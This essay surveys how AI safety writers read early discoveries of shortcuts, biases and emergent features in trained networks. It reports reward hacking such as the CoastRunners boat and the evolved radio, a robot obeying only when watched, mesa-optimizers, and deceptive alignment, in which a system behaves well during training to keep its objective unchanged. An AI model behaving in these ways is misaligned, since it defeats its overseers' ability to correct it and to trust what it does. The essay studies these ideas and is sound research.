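# How AI safety researchers read early discoveries of unplanned structure in neural networks

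## The discoveries and the people who wrote about safety

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical values. An automatic procedure called training sets these values from examples. Between about 2006 and 2020, researchers who looked closely at trained networks kept finding things that no designer had asked for. Some networks recognised an animal by the scenery around it. Others linked certain jobs with men and other jobs with women. One network, trained only to predict the next character in product reviews, contained a unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

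Did people writing about AI safety at the time take these discoveries as a warning that designers cannot know in advance what a trained system contains? Did later writers treat them as forerunners of capability elicitation, the attempt to get a trained model's best possible performance on a task? The answers depend on which parts of a network its designers decide.

### How training sets the weights

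In a review of the field for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain training with a system that has to tell houses, cars, people and pets apart. Engineers first collect a large set of images and label each one with its category. The network receives an image and produces a list of scores, one per category. An objective function then turns the gap between these scores and the desired ones into a single number, the error. For every adjustable number in the network, the training algorithm computes how much the error would rise if that number went up by a tiny amount, and it then moves the number slightly the other way. For one such number w, with error E, the step is

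w (new) = w (old) − η × ∂E/∂w

where η is a small step size. In practice the algorithm averages this calculation over a few images, makes the adjustment, takes another few images, and carries on until the average error stops falling. Engineers then measure the network on a test set, which holds images that played no part in training.

The adjustable numbers are called weights. LeCun and colleagues compare them to knobs and estimate that a typical system in 2015 had hundreds of millions of them. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the units in the layer below by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, most often one that turns negative values into zero.

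Engineers choose the data, the objective, the rule for adjusting weights and the architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect. They do not choose the weights themselves, so a trained network has contents they did not plan. In older systems, engineers spent much skill and labour designing by hand the properties that a program should look for in an image. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, removed that labour. *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), by the same three researchers, describes an approach in which people design or evolve the rules for changing connection strengths and the network learns its representations from data.

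A good score on the test set does not establish what a network has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a toy experiment, in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All three do well on a test set made in the same way. The network had learned to go by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes.

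### Features, and three kinds of discovery

A feature is a property of the input that a unit or combination of units in a trained network responds to. LeCun and colleagues report that in a network that classifies images, the first layer typically responds to edges at particular angles and places, the second to small arrangements of edges, and later layers to parts of familiar objects. Researchers could foresee that progression in outline, but not the individual features. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Chris Olah and his co-authors examined GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, and found several detectors for floppy ears, which seemed to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they detected.

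The discoveries that matter here fall under three names.

- A shortcut is a learned rule that works on the training and test data but relies on something other than what the designers meant. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that uses grass as a sign of a cow and fails on a cow at the beach.
- A social bias is a learned association or error pattern that treats groups of people differently. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found the analogy of their title in word representations that a program had learned from Google News articles.
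- An emergent feature is one that training produced although no label or instruction asked for it. The unit that tracked a reviewer's mood is the standard case, and Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported it.

Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Geirhos and colleagues consider this an example of shortcut learning as well as a fairness problem, though they add that only some unfair systems rely on shortcuts.

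### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" causes more confusion in this literature than any other, because writers use it to mean a fault in data, an injustice, and a property that every learning method must have.

Dataset bias is a regularity in how people collected the data that does not hold where the system is used. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, measured it by training a classifier to guess which of twelve object-recognition collections an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. Guessing at random would have scored about 8%. The best classifier scored 39%, and it was still improving as they added training images. To check whether the collections simply covered different subjects, they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections, and the classifier scored 61% where chance was 20%. Side views were especially common in Caltech-101,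 and racing cars in ImageNet.

When Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others, average performance fell from 53.4% to 27.5%. The drop varied widely: a classifier trained on the PASCAL collection lost 7% of its score, while one trained on Caltech-101 lost 73%. They used older methods with hand-designed image descriptors rather than deep networks, so dataset bias and the failures it causes were already known before deep learning took over the field.

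A model can learn social bias even from data that was collected properly. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) point out in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* that some of the associations their model learned from web text were accurate, such as those that matched the actual share of women in various careers. Such associations hold in the world where people will use the system, so they are not dataset bias in the sense above, but a program that acts on them may still treat a woman differently from a man.

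Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The term is not a criticism, since a program with no such preference could not generalize beyond its examples. The network that sorted stars from moons by position could do so because of its architecture. A convolutional network could not have used position in that way, because it runs the same detectors at every place in an image. Geirhos and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include the training data as well as the architecture, the objective and the method of adjusting weights. The narrower sense is more useful for this history because it separates surprises caused by gathering the wrong data from those caused by the learning method's own preferences.

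### The groups of readers

Computer-vision and speech researchers had largely given up on neural networks in the late 1990s. Neural networks were only starting to return to favour in 2006, and most of the field adopted them after 2012, when a deep network almost halved the error rate in a contest to recognise a thousand classes of object. People who wrote about the dangers of AI before then could not know that neural networks would become the dominant technique.

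The work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the risks of AI far more capable than any that existed at the time, shows that uncertainty. Many of its ideas circulated on LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's researchers, started in 2009. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from August 2013, compares how well humans can inspect neural networks, decision trees, evolutionary algorithms and systems built from logical statements. It rates neural networks poorly because their knowledge is spread across weights that are almost impossible to interpret, so engineers can test them on many cases without being able to say how they will behave on the rest. The post recommends investing disproportionately in methods that people can inspect, and in ways to make other methods easier to inspect. MIRI wanted to prevent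 a very powerful system whose reliability nobody could check.

A second community came out of mainstream machine learning. Its founding document is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted to prevent accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that may arise when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other implementation errors. They thought talk of superintelligent machines had made the discussion needlessly speculative, and they illustrated their five problems with an office cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it (side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking, also called specification gaming). It might respect its owners'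 wishes only when somebody checks, put a wet mop in a socket while trying things out, or behave on a factory floor in ways that were safe only in an office. This last problem is distributional shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. The researchers wanted systems that often perform well after such a shift and can tell when they are performing badly.

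Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network has learned by examining its internals. From 2017, much of it gathered around *Distill*, an online journal that Carter and Olah (2017) presented in its launch announcement as a home for human understanding of machine learning. *Feature Visualization* (2017), one of the journal's best-known articles, traces the field to a growing sense that people need to be able to interpret neural networks. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives three motives: confidence about how networks will behave in the world, the detection of bias, and scientific curiosity. It does not name safety in MIRI's sense as a motive. Olah did have it in mind, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher. Hubinger reports that Olah hoped to inspect a system before its release, see "what it actually learned",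 and discard it if the answer was dangerous. Hubinger warns that this is an interpretation of Olah's beliefs, so it is weaker evidence than Olah's own articles.

Fairness researchers wanted to stop automated decisions from discriminating. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, most of the field's technical work before 2016 concerned programs that classify individuals, with race or gender as a marked attribute. Word representations fell outside this work because they don't classify people, but search engines and programs that read CVs use them. In a University of Bath announcement (2017), Arvind Narayanan, one of Caliskan's co-authors, worried that AI systems may be perpetuating old patterns of bias that society is trying to leave behind.

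These groups had members in common. Olah co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and helped found *Distill*. Two of his co-authors on *Concrete Problems*, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, appear in the acknowledgements of MIRI's 2013 post. If a lesson from one group failed to reach another, it was probably not because the groups were unaware of each other.

### Main discoveries and texts

- Around 2006: interest in deep networks revives.
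- 2011: Torralba and Efros measure dataset bias in twelve image collections.
- 2012: a deep network wins the ImageNet contest by a wide margin.
- August 2013: MIRI publishes its post on transparency.
- June 2016: Amodei and colleagues define accidents and list five research problems.
- July and August 2016: Bolukbasi and colleagues and then Caliskan and colleagues report social bias in word representations. The second paper appears in *Science* the following April.
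- March 2017: *Distill* launches.
- April 2017: Radford and colleagues report the sentiment unit.
- November 2017 and March 2018: *Distill* publishes *Feature Visualization* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.
- 2019: Hubinger sets down Olah's views on safety.
- April 2020: Geirhos and colleagues collect a decade of cases under the name of shortcut learning.
- 2021: Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the journal's own front page, gives this as its last year of operation.

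### What counts as a warning

A text counts as a warning about unforeseen contents only if it names a discovery, generalises from it to what trained systems will contain, and treats this as a safety matter. The test is strict because it is easy, in hindsight, to read a warning into almost any of these texts.

MIRI's 2013 post makes a general argument about safety, but it doesn't meet the test's requirement for a discovery. It argues from the opacity of networks and mentions no case in which somebody examined one and found something unexpected. Torralba and Efros do report a discovery, which they treat as a fault in data collection. They generalise, complaining that researchers reject each collection for its biases and then build a new one with much the same trouble, but both this generalisation and their remedy are about collections of images.

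Writers of the time could also read these discoveries in other ways. Geirhos and colleagues retell the case of a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. A reader might conclude that its designers wrote down the wrong objective and should write a better one. Someone who finds that a network has learned a stereotype may see an injustice to correct for the sake of the people it affects. Radford and colleagues saw their sentiment unit as a promising result about learning without labels. A detector for drooping ears may simply be a curiosity. The same text can include several of these readings, as when a writer calls a discovery promising and later draws a warning from it.

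Papers on fairness are the hardest to classify. Writers of the period used "safety" narrowly. Amodei and colleagues, for example, list fairness as a related problem, alongside privacy and security, and keep it separate from the accidents that are their subject. This report follows that usage, so a text that only objects to discrimination counts as reading the discovery as an injustice, not a safety problem. One could instead say that every paper on social bias meets the third condition, since a biased hiring tool is plainly unsafe for the applicant it turns down. The narrower usage makes the test harder for fairness researchers to pass than for anyone else, even where they had seen the general point and put it in their own terms.

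## The argument that designers cannot know what training will produce

Early writers who worried about the contents of trained systems mostly did not begin with a discovery. They began with a general argument about training, and each of them usually gave only part of it. In full it has four premises and a conclusion:

- Training selects any internal structure that lowers the error.
- Many different structures lower it equally well.
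- Designers specify none of these structures.
- Tests cover only some of the inputs that the system will meet.
- Therefore a trained system may contain things that its designers did not foresee.

The conclusion that designers cannot know in advance what training will produce differs from the claim that networks are opaque, meaning that nobody can find out what a network contains even after training it. Either can be true without the other. A designer may be surprised by a branch in a ten-branch decision tree even though the tree is easy to read, and an opaque network might contain only what its designers expected.

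### How well the premises hold

Training can miss structures that would lower the error, because each small adjustment of the weights has to help more or less immediately. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that a complicated mechanism may bring no benefit until much of it is in place, so training may never reach it, even if it would perform well when complete. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that a trained model almost never satisfies its objective fully, even when the objective is perfect, because computing power is limited and engineers often stop training early on purpose. Useless structures can also survive. MIRI's 2013 post on transparency quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 1998 that evolved programs often carry many irrelevant components around the part that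 performs the task.

These corrections make it harder for a designer to list in advance what a network will contain. Instead of whatever lowers the error, the list would have to cover whatever lowers the error and training can reach, plus some leftovers.

The best evidence that many structures do equally well comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same system several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that fixes the starting weights. The copies scored equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on stress tests, which check a particular property the system will need in use. The paper reports this result in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Faulty data alone would not explain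 the differences, because it should have given every copy the same defect.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, offers a serious reply. An inductive bias can be soft, so that it favours some rules without ruling any out. Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial that has many terms, where the method penalises the higher powers of x more heavily. Endlessly many such curves pass through a set of points on a straight line, but the method returns the line. Large networks also prefer simple solutions, in Wilson's view, and a long-established result explains why that helps. With probability at least 1 − δ,

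R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ]

Here h is the learned rule, R̂(h) is its average error on n training examples, and R(h) is its expected error on new ones. Δ is the range of possible errors, and P(h) is the weight given to the rule before anyone looks at the data. If simple rules get more weight, a simple rule with a low training error should also do well on new examples. Researchers have computed informative bounds of this kind for models with billions of parameters.

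But the bound covers only new examples from the same source as the old ones, and it does not identify the rule. Sorting stars from moons by their position in the picture is a very simple rule that makes no mistakes on the training pictures, so its bound is excellent. Wilson's argument helps explain a network's accuracy, but a designer cannot use it to find out what the network has learned. Wilson also lists representation learning among the ways deep networks remain distinctive, and the argument about unforeseen contents is largely about representations.

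The choice of architecture can exclude some rules, as a convolutional network excludes sorting by position, so the claim that designers specify none of the structure is false as stated. But building a property into an architecture doesn't guarantee that the trained network will have it. Wilson reports that vision transformers, which have no such constraint, can learn to treat shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks do, because sampling artefacts partly spoil the convolutional networks' built-in consistency.

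Tests cover only a sample of a system's behavior, but designers have other ways to check it. They can run stress tests, such as comparing results across groups of people or changing one detail of an input, but someone must first think of the property to test. They can try to prove mathematically that the system has a property, if they can state that property exactly. They can also examine the system's internal workings.

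*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's main internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of values laid over the board. The researchers examined the channels by hand and could describe all but 21. They then wiped the memory of 37 channels that did not seem to store long-term plans, including the unexplained ones. The share of puzzles solved fell by 10.5%, so the part they understood least still contributed. The network is tiny beside a modern language model, but the result is enough to refute the claim that nobody can ever find out what training has produced. Because the researchers had to inspect the network after training, the result leaves open whether anyone could have listed its contents beforehand.

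The conclusion is only that a system may contain things its designers did not foresee. Whether those things matter for safety depends on what they are.

### Four things a designer may fail to foresee

- **How the objective can be satisfied.** The designer writes down a score and overlooks a way of earning it.
- **Which rule the system learned.** The network that sorted shapes by position had a rule its designers might not have wanted, although its score was perfect.
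- **Which abilities it gained.** A network that predicts the next character in reviews may also be able to tell whether a review is favourable.
- **Which goals it gained.** The system may search for actions that lead to some outcome, and the outcome may differ from the one its designers chose.

Safety writers often use the same examples for overlooked ways of earning a score and for learned rules, abilities or goals. An overlooked way of earning a score depends on the score and the environment, so someone could in principle have found it before training anything, whereas a learned rule, ability or goal is a property of the trained system.

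The evolved radio is one of those examples. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described in 2002 an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, by artificial evolution. A program generated candidate circuits, scored them, and recombined and mutated the best. Each candidate connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Layzell wanted a frequency of 25 kHz without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. In preliminary trials he had rewarded only oscillation, and this failed because transistors almost never oscillate by chance. So he also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz the score was

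fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency and k a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards steadiness. At 60 Hz or below, a circuit earned only a. The program took twenty readings at intervals of a tenth of a millisecond.

Ten of the twenty runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits were producing a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. These circuits were using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The waves stayed stable just long enough to earn the circuits a good score.

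The radio fits more than one of the four descriptions. Layzell had rewarded amplified noise without foreseeing where a circuit might get it. The circuits had also gained the ability to receive radio signals, which nobody had built into them. And they relied on a regularity of one room, much as a shortcut relies on a regularity of one data set. Some of the true oscillators depended on the room just as much, and stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Nothing suggests that any circuit had a goal.

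Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio, which they presented as only the second device ever to construct its own sensors in a way comparable to natural evolution. They argued that this is practically impossible in a simulation, where the programmer decides in advance what can affect what. They had loosened the usual rules of circuit design so that unusual solutions could appear. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) emphasised how hard evolved circuits are to analyse. Bird and Layzell could not fully explain the oscillators that did what Layzell wanted, but they did explain the radio.

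OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a simpler case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

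Here the researchers had overlooked a way of earning the score, but there is little evidence that they had overlooked anything more. They wanted the agent to learn steering and timing. Its behaviour is compatible with either a goal of collecting points or a set of fixed responses that happened to keep it in the lagoon. OpenAI did draw the general safety lesson that people find it hard to write down exactly what they want and so use imperfect substitutes, sometimes with dangerous results. This meets two parts of the test for a warning about unforeseen contents, the discovery and the concern for safety, but the lesson is about objectives in general rather than the contents of networks.

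Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues later kept that emphasis in *Specification gaming* (2020). They had collected about 60 cases, which they blamed on the specification of the task, not the learning algorithm. They compared the cases with Move 37, a surprising and very strong move by the Go program AlphaGo, because the same inventiveness is welcome when the objective is right. They also observed that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so a system's abilities affect which mistakes in an objective come to light.

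*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* cites the boat and the radio together as cases of optimising a proxy. It defines a pair of reward functions as unhackable if improving a system's expected score on one can never worsen its expected score on the other. It then proves that if the system may choose among all possible behaviours, including randomised ones, no pair is unhackable unless one of them is constant. Grouping the boat with the radio is fair as far as the scores go, but it leaves out the receiver, which is the more interesting part of the radio for anyone who wants to know what training might put into a system.

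### What the early statements rested on

Worries about inscrutable programs predate deep learning. MIRI's post quotes a 1977 passage in which Margaret Boden compared AI researchers with the Sorcerer's Apprentice and asked for programs whose workings are explicit. The post also quotes Whitby, who wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of older AI, which relied on explicit search and stored knowledge, were nothing compared with those of neural networks and genetic algorithms. He said that people could test such software on a number of cases but would typically never know exactly how it worked, and that it seemed inscrutable "often almost by definition".

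Whitby's point is about opacity and the limits of testing. The quoted passage mentions no network in which somebody found something strange, and the phrase "almost by definition" suggests he did not think he needed an example. Because his claim does not rest on discoveries, each successful inspection of a network counts against it.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the example of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not store a good move for every position because there are far too many positions. Even if they could have, a program that repeated their own choices would have played no better than they did. To build a stronger player, they had to give up predicting its particular moves, but they were still justifiably confident that those moves would tend to lead to a win.

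Bostrom, a philosopher, and Yudkowsky contrast an AI that acts in many situations nobody has imagined with a toaster, whose designer can picture the bread and the heating element and needs to picture little else. They conclude that engineers will have to verify what such an AI is trying to do, because they cannot verify its behaviour in every situation.

Deep Blue was a real system whose programmers could not foresee its moves, but they had written its search procedure and knew that it searched for winning positions. The example therefore supports the argument about training less than it seems to. It also shows that unpredictable behaviour can be harmless when people know the goal, and the designers of a trained network do not start with that knowledge. The same chapter also discusses learned systems, using an imagined mortgage lender whose network discriminates by race, but there its argument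 relies on the network's opacity, as Whitby's did.

In his 2013 post for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser also relied on opacity when he compared neural networks with other methods. His material on evolutionary methods draws more directly on experience, because Mitchell was describing what people found when they tried to work out evolved programs by hand. Logical methods did best, since people can read their statements and sometimes prove things about them. But Muehlhauser also quoted John Fox's 1993 warning that such proofs are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate conditions and hazards, so even a fully transparent system can meet a situation that nobody thought of.

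Muehlhauser then raised three questions that weaken his own comparison. A logical system with 200 rules may be clearer than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but he asked whether that is still true at 100,000. He also asked whether it helps to sort systems by method, when one can express the same model in either form, and how much of a system's transparency comes from the interface people use to inspect it rather than from the system itself. A note in the 2013 post mentions a technique that Andrew Ng had described in 2011, which reveals what a unit has learned by finding the inputs that activate it most. Muehlhauser listed it as a possible route to transparency and reported no surprises from it. Interpretability researchers later found unexpected features in much the same way.

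### Where unforeseen abilities fit among accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* moved the discussion from opacity to causes. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the designers' process went wrong:

| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| The designer wrote down the wrong objective | Side effects, reward hacking |
| The designer has the right objective but cannot afford to check it often | Scalable oversight |
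| The objective is right, but the data are poor or too few, or the model cannot express the right answer | Safe exploration, distributional shift |

AI safety researchers classify the evolved radio, a circuit that was supposed to keep time but became a radio instead, as reward hacking. The classification fits, since the score did reward the wrong thing. But treating the radio as a mistake in the objective makes a better objective the obvious remedy, and leaves out the question of how a handful of transistors came to receive radio signals.

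"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions transparency only in its list of related problems, alongside fairness, as a single question about how people can understand what complicated systems are doing. Research that might reveal unforeseen structure inside a network therefore falls outside the paper's five main problems, even though Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, was a leading figure in that research.

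The scheme has no category for an unforeseen ability, though several passages come close. Amodei and colleagues write that designers can program a robot helicopter to avoid every catastrophe only when the possible catastrophes are few and known in advance. They doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every disruption a robot might cause. They also expect exploitable flaws in a reward to become more likely as an agent and its available strategies grow more complex. These passages are about events in the world or routes to reward that nobody can fully list. Amodei and colleagues treat ability only as something that makes one of the listed problems worse.

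This is a reasonable choice for a paper about accidents. An ability harms nobody until something uses it, so a classification by cause can treat it as a contributing factor. The paper describes distributional shift as a problem of systems that perform badly on unfamiliar data without detecting the problem. That category could be stretched to include abilities that training never called on, since they may first appear in use, but in those cases the system is better at something than anyone knew. An engineer who worked through the five problems would therefore have no particular reason to look for such abilities.

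### Training a system that pursues a goal

Three years later, Hubinger and colleagues considered the possibility of unforeseen goals. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. This definition depends on a system's internal workings, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle. The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for good weights, and they call its objective the base objective. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

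The paper gives two main reasons why training might favour such a network. One is variety. Suppose a system faces N situations, each of which needs a different solution. Training has a total effort P to spend. It can use some of this to build a search procedure of strength x, at a cost of f(x), and spread the rest over the N situations as ready-made responses. The effort that reaches each situation is then

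(P − f(x)) / N + x

In a toy model from Hubinger and colleagues, the drawback of a little more search is divided among N situations, while each situation gets the full benefit, so search becomes more worthwhile as N grows. They admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications. Their other argument is about compression. A general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of turns for one long maze, so a preference for simple solutions could favour search.

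The network's objective may then differ from the one used in training. The paper puts the relation as follows, with θ for the weights and π for the behaviour they produce:

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Training picks the weights whose behaviour scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects that choice only through behaviour, so training can produce any mesa-objective that leads to good behaviour during training. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might come to seek doors or to seek red things, and training does not distinguish between the two. An agent that seeks red things might navigate expertly to the wrong objects in a building with blue doors.

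Hubinger and colleagues expect most objectives that fit the training data to be wrong, because wrong objectives far outnumber the right one and some will be simpler. They also describe a worse possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that training will not change its objective. To do this, the system would need an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights, some understanding that training is selecting it, and an expectation that the selection will end.

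The researchers supported this with theory and almost no observations. This was deliberate, because they thought the phenomenon would arise mainly in more advanced systems and would be hard to recognise in a network that nobody could interpret. They thought the closest existing work was on networks that, according to their makers, had learned their own learning procedure. They also compared the ambiguity of objectives to the known tendency of classifiers to fail on new data or on slightly altered images. The paper therefore uses discoveries as an analogy and bases its inference to learned goals on the argument about selection. The researchers called their work "still only speculative".

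Stronger evidence came from the Sokoban network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose designers had given it no explicit model of how the game responds to moves. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal values, to predict for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than ones that saw only the board. The agent formed a route, dropped it if it proved impossible, and built another. By altering the internal values, the researchers could make the agent follow a different plan.

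Taufeeque and colleagues then traced much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, while a negative signal travels back from obstacles and eliminates dead ends. When the researchers wiped the memory of the 59 channels that hold these routes, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. They conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They also found a small gap between the learned objective and the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the network's representation of a route doesn't record its length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one.

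There is strong evidence that the Sokoban network plans, but weaker evidence that it has a goal. The 2019 definition requires an objective that the system represents explicitly, and Taufeeque and colleagues say only that they believe the channels resemble a measure of value, while listing several ways in which they do not. The planning was not a complete surprise, because the network is recurrent, meaning that it passes information from one step to the next, and Hubinger and colleagues had said that recurrent networks were more likely than others to develop internal search. Taufeeque and colleagues say it remains unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

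Some recent texts are more confident than the evidence allows. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, treats learned optimisation as a structural feature of capable systems and repeats the reasons given in 2019 as pressures that make it likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) relates the idea back to shortcuts by comparing a learned goal with the rule of a classifier that has learned to call white animals dogs. Such a rule only has to agree with the objective on the training data. The comparison explains how a wrong goal could survive training, but the classifier has learned a rule about colour, and there is no need to suppose that it has a goal.

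## The tank story as a warning about learned concepts

In August 2008, eleven years before Hubinger and colleagues published their theory of learned goals, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* used a story about a classifier that learned the wrong rule to warn about the goals of future AI. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network that could detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers collected 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained a network on half of each set until it labelled them all correctly. A network can do that by memorising each photograph, so the researchers tested it on the 100 they had kept back, and it got every one right. They delivered it to the Pentagon, which soon returned it, complaining that it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the photographs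 of tanks came from cloudy days and all the photographs of plain forest from sunny days.

Yudkowsky said the story might never have happened. He had come across several versions, sometimes told as fact, and had not found an original source. He still thought it illustrated a basic problem, which is that past success gives no statistical guarantee of future success after even a slight distributional shift. The photographs the researchers held back for testing could not reveal the mistake, because the weather differed between photographs with and without tanks in the same way as in the training set.

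### Counting the possible concepts

Yudkowsky supported the story with a count. A black-and-white image that is 256 pixels on a side has 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels. Each pixel is either black or white, so the number of possible images is

2^65,536

which has 19,729 digits when written out. A concept, in the sense used here, is any rule that sorts images into members and non-members. It gives every possible image a yes or a no, so the number of possible concepts is

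2^(2^65,536)

The same reasoning is easier to follow with an image two pixels wide and two high. Each of its 4 pixels is black or white, so there are 16 possible images and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to classify them as yes or no. If a teacher labels 10 of the images, 2^6 = 64 rules agree with those labels, because each of the other six images can be classified either way. For any one of those six, 32 of these rules give yes and 32 give no. In general, after a teacher labels n of N possible images, 2^(N − n) rules still fit, and they split evenly between yes and no on each unlabeled image.

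If all these rules counted equally, the labels would give no reason to expect one answer over the other on a new image, and a learner would need a label for every possible image. Real learners need far fewer, so Yudkowsky concluded that supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias.

That conclusion is sound, but the count doesn't show which rule a real network will learn, or even that it will probably learn a bad one. Nearly all of the possible rules are arbitrary lists of yes-or-no answers that no network could store. A network with 100 million weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^3,200,000,000 different settings, so it can represent at most that many rules, which is a negligible fraction of the total. Training also doesn't choose evenly among those settings.

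The tank story also shows that the number of rules that fit the data does not predict which one a network will learn. A rule picked at random from all those that fitted the first 100 photographs would have had about one chance in 10^30 of classifying the other 100 correctly. The network in the story got them all right, so it must have been strongly biased toward certain rules, in this case one based on brightness. As with the stars and moons, the wrong rule was also very simple. Only experiments can show how often real networks learn the rule their designers meant.

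### Smiling faces

The post criticised a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard suggested building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward the more intelligent machines and unhappiness would punish them.

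Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine an AI trained with three pictures of smiles as positive examples and pictures of some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Later the AI becomes far more intelligent than people and encounters things that were not in its training, including galaxies, tiny factories and smiley faces made of a few molecules. One rule that fits the training data counts the molecular faces as smiles, and another does not. The AI learns one or the other depending on how it generalises, but the correct rule depends on what people want, which is not a property of the pictures. An AI with the first rule and enough power would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

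People find it obvious that such a face isn't a smile in the relevant sense. Yudkowsky thought this was because they already know they would not want an AI to produce it. He called "smile", in this sense, an unnatural category, meaning that its boundary depends on a complicated set of human values. New technology keeps creating cases that people have not yet had to judge by those values. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in such a case did not affect which pictures counted as living.

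### Hibbard's reply

The two men had already argued about this in public. In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that contained both the tank story and the molecular faces. Hibbard objected on several mailing lists on 5 June (*Re: Two draft papers*, 2006), and the exchange ran for ten days. He put the messages on one page with a summary of his case (*Reply to AIRisk*, 2006).

Hibbard had never proposed a neural network like the one in the story. His framework was reinforcement learning, which separates a system's motives from its means of achieving them and leaves the choice of algorithm open. In his message of 15 June 2006, he gave evolution and science as examples: survival rewards useful mutations, and successful predictions reward theories. He believed that human brains also learn by reinforcement, through algorithms nobody yet understood. People learn what others mean by a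 smile, so the failure of one primitive classifier could hardly show that every system that learns by reinforcement must fail.

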